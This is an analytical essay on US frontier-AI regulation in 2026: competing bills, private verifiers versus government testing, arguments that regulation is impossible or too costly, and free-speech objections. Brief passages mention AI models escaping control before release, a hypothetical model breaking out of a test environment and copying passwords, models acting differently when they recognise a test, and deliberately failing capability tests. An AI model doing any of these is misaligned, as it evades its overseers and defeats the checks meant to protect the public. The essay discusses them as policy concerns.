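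The secretary of commerce would decide whether to stop a model. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for other breaches, and wilful violation would be a crime.

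This power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. So a model that poses such a risk today might qualify even if nobody expects a disaster this year, though a developer's lawyers would certainly dispute that reading.

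### What changed in November

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would have left alone general laws, laws protecting minors, and state rules about how people use AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the equivalent clause in the June draft would have lasted three years and covered state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

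The proposal lost some likely supporters because it would override state law in this way, which is known as preemption. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gave the July bill a similarly mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

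Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November (Targeted News Service). The revised bill no longer preempts stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It still relies on IVOs, gives the government power to block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The revision has made the bill more acceptable to the states and to safety advocates, but Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one. Trahan says that they are still talking.

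### The race to the bottom

The obvious weakness of a regulatory market is that developers choose their own regulator. Imagine that one IVO takes three months to assess a new model and another takes three weeks. A developer in a hurry will hire the second, and the first must speed up or lose business. Neither has to be corrupt for standards to fall. The quick one may sincerely believe that three weeks is enough, and with no catastrophe to prove it wrong, nobody can easily show that it is not. (Evidence from other industries on whether auditors stay independent of the clients who pay them is a subject of its own.)

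The FRONTIER Act's market would be especially exposed to this because it would be very small. If only about five companies had to retain an IVO, each would make up a fifth of the market on average, and an IVO with one client would fail if that client left. Hadfield and Clark's argument for competition works better when there are hundreds of buyers, because no single buyer can then put a regulator out of business by leaving.

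The bill offers some protection. The Commerce Department would license and oversee IVOs, and could presumably refuse those that were too close to the industry. The bill would prohibit IVOs from making material misrepresentations in their reports. An IVO could subcontract specialised parts of an assessment but would be responsible for all of the work. Congress's audit office would report every year on the state of the IVO market and on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

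These measures would probably catch an IVO that lied or had an obvious financial tie. They would do less to stop IVOs across the whole market from gradually becoming more lenient, as the objection predicts. The government could address that more directly by assigning IVOs to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry, so that an IVO would not lose business by being strict. But developers would then no longer choose their IVO, which would remove most of the competition that was supposed to improve the methods. A compromise would be to let IVOs compete for licences on the quality of their methods, but not for clients.

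A firmer pass mark set by the government would also help. The Washington Examiner piece describes a version of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal in which CAISI would define acceptable risk with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. IVOs would report to CAISI at least twice a year. They could hardly compete by lowering the pass mark, though they could still compete by applying it leniently.

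Anthropic has argued for a looser arrangement. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Requiring the government to go through a court has some merit, because a judge is harder for an administration to pressure than a cabinet secretary. Dropping the licence is harder to defend, because it removes the main check on a race to the bottom.

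### The case for government limits and government testing

On 16 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate, asking them to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They cited whistleblower accounts and a series of incidents that summer in which groups of AI agents had misbehaved. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about models that escaped control before release, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what a company allows. They wanted compulsory independent audits, with models examined before being deployed either inside or outside the company. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

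The letter does not say that government employees must run the tests. Someone could accept all of its demands and still prefer licensed verifiers, as long as the government set the standard they applied. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, treats CAISI and the IVOs as two strong ways to make sure that somebody vets a model before its release.

The SAFE AI Act goes further and would have the government do the testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy argued more mildly that companies ought to show they have "done their homework" before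 powerful systems go into wide use.

As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through actions nobody had intended.

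The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into developing them, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other bill before Congress includes such a power. An IVO would struggle to impose such limits, since a private verifier with one client can't see the whole industry and has no authority to slow it down.

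Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a full licensing system for the release of advanced models but, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on IVOs for the testing. The state would therefore hold a veto without employing the testers. Under another proposed framework, CAISI would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any of them, which the Institute for Security and Technology identified as a weakness.

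A government tester does not have to win clients, which removes the incentive to compete by lowering standards. It may also know more about some dangers than any private firm, because much of what is known about biological and nuclear weapons is secret. And if a test is wrong, voters can hold the government responsible.

### Doubts about the state

The federal testing centre may not be able to do all this. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and Congress often appropriates less than it authorises. Even the full amount would be about 3% of the yearly AI spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but the centre would also have to compete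 with those companies for staff.

A strict law can be ineffective if the agency enforcing it lacks capacity. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer may release its model after a deadline even if CAISI has not finished checking it. The institute concluded that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Without a deadline, an overworked agency would delay every model, including harmless ones, and developers would have some reason to complain. IVOs could ease the shortage, because they can charge developers fees and set staff salaries accordingly. This is probably the best practical argument for them, and it may explain why two of the three main bills use them.

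The other doubt is about independence, since a government verifier depends on the administration in office just as a private one depends on its clients. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. A president might want a friendly company's model released early or a hostile company's model held back, and a vague standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" would make either easy to justify. Policy can also shift without any favouritism. In 2026 administration officials took up risks they had recently dismissed, and they or their successors could change their minds again.

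Legal procedure can limit this. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the secretary to give written reasons for each order and send the order to Congress. Orders would have expired, and developers could have appealed them. The act also named a single place where federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would have stopped other agencies from imposing restrictions of their own on those grounds. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process as well. But procedure works better against an unjustified ban than against an unjustified approval, because a company whose model is approved has no reason to appeal.

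Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, developers may have replaced the models that Congress had in mind. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the bills, but they call this delay its biggest problem.

### How Washington influences releases now

The government already influences releases without any of these laws. OpenAI planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, but after it told officials what the models could do, they asked it to begin with a preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI did so and told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American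 Progress, a liberal think tank, sees this as the point when government approval of frontier releases became established practice.

Nobody has to approve such a request in public or defend it in court. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published the framework behind it, so it was unclear which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

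A request of this kind has much less legal force than an order, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat the two alike. The practice is quicker than the bills, and it did lead to a check before a release. It also has most of the faults that critics fear in state control, since outsiders cannot tell what the limit is or whether officials apply it equally. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the current approach into law. On this view, Congress is choosing partly between a licensing system with published rules and one without them.

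Senators have also been working on a law. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and the government to be able to block unsafe models. Their September draft would have overridden state AI laws, a step the coalition letter opposed two days later.

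By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the July FRONTIER Act as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
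|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York disclosure laws | The developer | Mainly the developer | The developer | California's in force; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | The developer | An internal team and an auditor the developer hires | The developer | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
| Regulatory market (Hadfield and Clark) | The government, as an outcome | A licensed private regulator that the developer chooses | Depends on the law that creates the market | A general design |
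| FRONTIER Act, July version | A formula in the bill, which the IVO applies | A yearly auditor and, for the largest developers, an IVO | The secretary of commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Not enacted; Trahan has issued a revision |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No binding federal standard | IVOs | The government | Not enacted |
| Current federal practice | The administration, in an unpublished framework | Federal officials, using what developers show them | The developer, at the administration's request | In use without a statute |
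| MONITOR Act | The government, through its licensing rules | IVOs | The government, by withholding approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The secretary of commerce | Discussion draft |

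## The case that regulating AI is impossible or too hard

The bills before Congress all assume that somebody can tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one, that a law can define the systems it covers, and that the work is affordable. Sceptics doubt one or more of these assumptions. Some rely on a mathematical proof and others on the record of overstretched agencies, so their arguments have to be judged separately. Hardly any oppose all rules, and several propose their own.

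### What mathematics rules out

The boldest claim comes from computer science. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that for a machine far more intelligent than people, "total containment is, in principle, impossible". *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the same mathematics to rules about how AI software behaves. It concludes that "better algorithms cannot solve undecidable problems", meaning problems for which no procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

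The proof starts from the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. Running the program does not always answer this, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

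In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. For any program, one can write a second that runs the first in isolation and then harms people if the first finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore answer Turing's question of whether any given program stops, which no procedure can do.

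*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program passed a test that covered every even number up to about two million, but nobody can certify that it is safe.

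The theorem is correct, but regulators do not have to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, an inspector can gather good evidence about one system. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, but concedes that such a system might still be hard to predict in practice.

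Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate checks are possible, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" at best. Regulators of drugs and aircraft have never eliminated error either. An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), notes that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. The researchers doubted that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence.

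A regulator could also permit only designs that someone can check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that developers can build an unlimited number of provably compliant systems by combining parts already proved compliant. It also describes a filter that replaces any bad output with an acceptable default. A filter on the triage model might mark every patient with chest pain as urgent, whatever the model had decided, and that guarantee would be easy to check. A filter for "harmful advice" would be much harder to write, because somebody would first have to define harmful advice exactly.

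Some computer systems already work this way. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. Such checks can reject many safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's tests on toy machines, a crude rule that banned any machine containing a forbidden instruction passed 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

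Rice's theorem also does not apply to any rule about how a system is made. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is pessimistic about verifying behaviour, but notes that properties of a program's description, such as its size, fall outside the theorem. Rules that require a developer to keep logs, protect a model from theft or report how much computation training used also fall outside it.

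For many AI systems, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. A triage model that reads a record of fixed length and always finishes could, in principle, be run on every possible record. But if each record held 300 bits, there would be about 10⁹⁰ possible records, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves something similar about programs with a time limit. A checker that is never wrong can exist, but on some programs it must run for about as long as the limit.

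Testers therefore have to rely on samples, which often work well. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe one. The hard cases were programs written to defeat the checker. This is only mildly reassuring, since random programs are nothing like AI models, and a model that recognises a test may act like one of the hard cases. Regulators would need experiments, not Rice's theorem, to learn how useful AI built from checkable parts would be and how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

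### Defining AI

A law has to say what it covers, and experts do not agree on what AI is. The lawyer Matthew Scherer set out this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Most definitions refer to human intelligence, which is poorly defined, and people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once machines do it routinely. Scherer still proposed regulating AI, through an agency that would certify systems as safe.

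Governments in the United States have already struggled to decide what counts as AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* reports that at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. When New York City set up a task force on automated decisions, officials had the opposite worry, that rules "would apply to every calculator and Excel document".

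Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the decision they want to regulate instead of defining intelligence. A law could cover any software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It would then apply to a spreadsheet that did the ranking, which seems right, because a spreadsheet can also wrongly rank a heart attack patient last. This approach also addresses most of the concern about calculators.

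Rules that cover models with certain capabilities come closer to addressing what people fear, such as help with making nerve gas. But someone has to test for those capabilities, and Guha and colleagues point out that developers and users can add capabilities after the test through further training, better prompts or connections to other software. Rules that cover certain developers are simpler to apply. An accountant can check the revenue and spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, although those thresholds would miss a dangerous laboratory that earned very little. Computation is also fairly easy to measure, but better training methods let smaller models do what only large ones could do before.

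None of these definitions is exact, but laws rarely are. Drafters could test a proposed definition on a few hundred real systems and count how many harmless ones it catches and how many dangerous ones it misses. They would need to change a definition that did badly, but a few mistakes about minor products would not justify giving up on the law.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsealed roads.

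Guha and colleagues give a more recent example of early alarm, which they think strongly resembles the fears about AI and bioweapons in 2023. In 2010 a company announced that it had made a life form from a computer-designed genome, and some people called for restrictions on the science in case amateurs built deadly viruses. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The comparison is useful, but a danger that has not appeared after a decade may still appear later, and AI models have become far more capable since 2023.

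The dilemma is a problem for waiting as well as for acting early. American states that regulated boilers only after decades of explosions had to tolerate many of the old lap-seam boilers already in use. AI may become harder to control in the same way once hospitals and banks depend on it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

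Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that people can correct later. In that spirit, Guha and colleagues suggest collecting reports of AI accidents, much as the Food and Drug Administration collects reports of drug side effects. Such reports would help a regulator learn what goes wrong before it writes detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act's orders expire, which also limits the harm from a mistake. Legislators can also decide now what a developer must do if a test ever finds a certain capability, which imposes little burden if the capability never appears.

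These measures work when there is some warning before most of the harm is done. A biased hiring tool makes many bad decisions, and a regulator who notices after the first thousand can still prevent the rest. With an engineered pandemic, regulators might have no such chance. It is uncertain how much of the danger from AI resembles the hiring tool, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about how early to regulate.

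### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of AI policy is misdirected. In their March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The danger is in the file rather than the wording, and the model that wrote the email has no access to the file. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails at all. A mail scanner is better placed to stop the attack because it can examine the file or the link.

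On this view, rules and defences should mostly deal with what people do with AI. To prevent biological attacks, for instance, a government might control laboratory materials, which an attacker needs whether the instructions come from a chatbot or a library. Guha and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, finding that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those students had obtained from chatbots in a widely reported exercise on pandemics.

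Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, since a host can review hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern that no single request would reveal. Many of the large developers host their own models, so even this argument leads to some regulation of the companies that make them.

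Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it "sometimes makes sense to perform safety interventions at the model level". The distinction between downstream and upstream safety in McDermid, Jia and Habli's *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) helps show when. In downstream safety, the traditional approach, engineers assess a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Upstream safety covers dangers that do not belong to any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. The triage company's faulty evidence was a downstream problem because it concerned particular hospitals and patients.

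An AI model could cause harm before it has any users. For example, a new model being tested on its developer's own network might break out of the test environment and copy the company's passwords. A rule about medical or financial uses would not apply, because nobody would have used the model for anything yet. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) objects that many policy proposals ignore the difficulties of "safely creating powerful AI". Checking a product before its sale comes too late if creating it is the dangerous part. The coalition letter of September 2026 cited models that had escaped control before release, which makes this danger less hypothetical.

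Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to measure marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. In early 2024 they reported that openly released models added little risk in finding software flaws, but substantial risk in making intimate images of people without their consent. Such findings can go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's Mythos suggests. The case for regulating only how models are used would be strong if new models kept adding little risk and could do no harm inside the companies that build them, but a regulator would have to keep measuring both.

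### What agencies can manage

A rule can make sense in principle and still fail because nobody can carry it out. Guha and colleagues examine whether four common proposals could be carried out, and warn that rules written without regard to compliance may turn out to be "window dressing".

Even disclosure, which seems the least expensive of these proposals because the company does most of the work, may fail because a law can demand information that does not exist. Researchers disagree about how to explain a model's individual decisions, and developers may be unable to predict what harm a new system will do. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody checks it. For example, after federal agencies abandoned random sampling, a government watchdog concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

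Registration would require developers to give the government details of certain models, but it is hard to decide which ones. Size and computation are imperfect guides to danger, and companies adjust their products to stay below a threshold. When the United States banned exports of its fastest AI chips to China, Nvidia designed slower chips that the ban did not cover. A developer might also make a model fail a test of its abilities to avoid registering it. If the criteria are too broad, the register will fill up with harmless models, since the sharing site Hugging Face alone already held more than 120,000 models in 2023.

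Registration also needs enforcement. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, with fines that can reach thousands of dollars a day. Almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, yet officials avoided imposing penalties.

A licensing agency would need a standard for deciding who gets a licence. Guha and colleagues think it would be hard to write one that ignores how a model will be used, since people may use the same model to write poems and to sort patients. The agency would also have to supervise licence holders, and the cost of a licence could keep out new competitors.

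Guha and colleagues thought that audits could be effective but were expensive and required agreed criteria. An auditor cannot check that a system is fair until someone chooses among several definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible. When the paper was written, no federal agency was well placed to carry out AI audits, and Guha and colleagues thought it notoriously difficult to ensure that private auditors were independent and accurate.

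Even a clear numerical standard can make an AI tool worse. A guideline in American employment law treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate. If a firm hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, it should hire at least 40 of every 100 women. Guha and colleagues explain that developers often meet this target by removing data closely linked to sex or race. If the removed data was the best predictor of job performance, the tool becomes less accurate and arguably less fair.

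Guha and colleagues ask legislators to specify which harm they want to reduce, and would leave some problems to laws that aren't about AI. Many of the obstacles they describe come from a lack of money, staff or political will. For example, officials could have fined the sponsors of those clinical trials but chose not to. Their scepticism is most convincing about rules that cover all AI. The number of models is a serious problem for a register of every AI system, but much less of one for a law that covers only the handful of companies at the frontier. For a narrow rule like that, a legislature can estimate how many inspectors it needs and find out whether there is funding for them.

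### Costs, large companies and China

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some kinds of system. These are upper estimates, so compliance might cost much less for a typical system.

Marino and Lane think money is only part of the problem. Some AI systems combine dozens of models and change so often that a human assessor's report may be out of date by the time it is finished. They call manual compliance "destined to fail" and propose software that would continuously monitor a system, detect violations and repair them. This software is still a research plan. It would need accurate information from suppliers whom nobody has reason to trust, and no one has yet solved the problem of checking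 that information.

High fixed costs favour large companies. A €400,000 bill would take 20% of yearly revenue from a firm that earns €2 million, but less than 0.01% from one that earns €5 billion. Rules meant to restrain powerful developers could therefore protect them from competition. Guha and colleagues saw a similar pattern within the government, where large agencies found it easier than small ones to list their uses of AI.

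Legislators can reduce this effect by requiring less of small firms, as American securities law does. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its heaviest duties for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. This approach does not help small firms that make products for hospitals or banks, because a small firm's triage model can hurt patients as badly as a large firm's.

Another economic objection is that China may take the lead in AI if American developers have to wait for approval and Chinese developers do not. The world may then end up with less carefully built AI as well as a changed balance of power. The Trump administration at first reasoned this way. Guha and colleagues add that compulsory disclosure could hurt American competitiveness by making developers publish technical details.

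China regulates AI, for instance by requiring labels on generated content, but its rules may not slow its developers as much as an American licensing system would. The objection is stronger against some rules than others. A three-month review of every model could use up much of a developer's lead, while a duty to report accidents would take hardly any time. Developers can give sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, and rules that protect models from theft might help the United States stay ahead. Anyone who makes this argument against a particular bill should estimate how long the bill would delay a release and compare that with the current lead.

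### Voluntary standards as a second-best

If state regulation is so difficult, private standards might work better. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that voluntary standards, written by bodies open to companies, academics and civil society, are the most promising "second-best" approach to governing AI. An ideal regulator would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap, but they believe no institution can be all four, partly because democratic procedures take time and the people who know most about the technology often have a stake in it. They therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it exists, and consider it a fallacy to reject either for falling short of the ideal.

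In their comparison, private standards draw more directly on people who work with the technology and can change faster than laws. Rival standards can compete, so that firms learn which practices work. A standard can also spread across borders without a treaty. Mueller and Yoo point to the internet, mobile networks and encryption, all of which rely heavily on standards of this kind. (How quickly standards bodies have managed to write standards for AI is a separate matter.)

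The main weakness of voluntary standards is that nobody has to follow them. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this, along with the risk that industry will capture the bodies that write the standards. They believe careful design and government support can make both problems manageable.

The examples from the internet may make this look easier than it is. Companies have a strong reason to follow the standard for sending web pages, because a product that ignores it won't work with anyone's browser. But a product that ignores a safety standard may still work well and reach customers sooner.

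Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with traditional government regulation. They give less attention to mixed arrangements like the boiler code, which a private society wrote and states made compulsory. Such an arrangement could keep much of the expertise they value without relying on developers' goodwill. Their case for keeping standards voluntary would be much stronger if AI developers regularly followed voluntary safety standards even when doing so cost them money or delayed a release.

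## The case that regulating AI means regulating speech

If a standard for what a chatbot may output is really a rule about speech, a government could lack the right to impose much AI regulation, even if it has the money, inspectors and tests it needs. The legal version of this objection is mainly American and rests on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech.

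American judges uphold some rules that affect speech. A content rule, which applies to an output because of the message it conveys, normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the rule is tightly fitted to a compelling reason, and it usually loses. Rules aimed at something other than the message face an easier test called intermediate scrutiny, as do most limits on advertising. Some requirements to state plain facts about a product face an even easier test. Much of the litigation over AI is about which test applies.

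Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech non-profit, raised this objection before a House subcommittee in February 2024 (FIRE, *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on 'chilling threat' to free speech*, 2024). A year later Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies whether Biden officials had pressed them to censor AI. A policy proposed under President Trump has drawn the objection too. In July 2026 The Future of Free Speech (2026), a research group in Nashville, argued that the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would make the government the arbiter of truth.

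### Speaking and listening through a model

The objection can rest on the free-speech rights of the people who develop and use AI, even if chatbots have no rights themselves. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, focus on these people because AI programs seem to have "no self to express". A developer chooses training data and corrects answers, somewhat as a newspaper hires and edits reporters, but often cannot predict what the model will produce. Volokh and colleagues therefore find it hard to say whether the developer has a free-speech claim of its own.

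Proponents put more weight on the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive propaganda mailed by foreign governments, relying on the rights of the recipients rather than the senders. Similarly, a ban on reading Aristotle would plainly violate his readers' rights, even though he has no constitutional rights himself. By the same reasoning, a state could not stop chatbots from criticising the government or discussing abortion. People also use models to draft their own speech, and courts already protect the use of some tools for creating speech, such as cameras used to film the police.

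At a September 2026 panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, also compared AI regulation to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper. Such a tax violates the First Amendment, he said, even if the state leaves the newspaper's articles alone. The Supreme Court struck down a tax of that kind in 1983.

The best-known ruling on chatbot output gave this argument only partial support. A mother blamed her 14-year-old son's suicide on his conversations with a Character Technologies chatbot and sued the company. The company compared the chatbot to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that the company had failed to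 explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway left open whether chatbot output can be speech. She was "not prepared" to call it speech "at this stage", but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive information, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. The parties then settled, according to the website swspeech.pages.dev, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

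Peter Salib, a law professor, gives the fullest reply in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024). He argues that a chatbot's outputs are not its developer's speech because, unlike a video game whose designers write the dialogue, a chatbot can produce almost any statement, including ones its developer has never considered and would reject. Nor are they the user's speech, since asking a question is different from stating the answer. Salib would still give AI some protection as a tool that helps people speak, but less than speech itself receives. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that hearing a sound, such as a tree falling in a forest, does not make it speech. It accepts that people keep their rights when they use a model to express their own ideas.

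The dispute is largely about whether a right to listen can exist when nobody is speaking. Aristotle and the foreign propagandists at least meant something by their words. Yet a law against chatbots criticising the governor would be censorship by any ordinary standard, even if no person had composed the criticism. But the triage model's label "urgent" is also information people read, and hardly anyone thinks a limit on its errors is censorship. Treating all output as speech, or none of it, therefore doesn't give a sensible answer in both cases.

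Courts more readily treat AI output as protected speech when a person adopts it as their own message. A creator of political parodies challenged California's restrictions on AI-made election content. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and made the order permanent in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, which Coleman (2026) presented to Kentucky legislators on FIRE's behalf. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's own answer gets the same protection. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful.

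### Code and model weights

The argument that software is speech comes from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. American export rules required a licence to publish some encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules, and in 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that source code, the form in which programmers write and read programs, was expression. But the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. People still cite *Bernstein* as proof that code is speech, though it is not binding precedent.

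*Junger v. Daley*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 2000, is firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that what a program can do could justify regulating it, and sent the case back to the trial court. A year later the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the code was expressive but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the order dealt with what the program did.

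It is less clear whether model weights, the numbers that training produces, are expressive. A programmer can learn an idea by reading Bernstein's code, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can understand them by reading them. Developers can reply that their choices about data and training shape the weights. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has argued in court that developing a model is an "expressive act". A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better free-speech claim than a company that sells access to a model.

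No appeals court has settled this. If judges followed the DVD case, developers could win some protection for weights and still lose a challenge to a rule about something like a model's ability to break into computers. The government could then still regulate models, but the claim that code is speech would limit how it did so.
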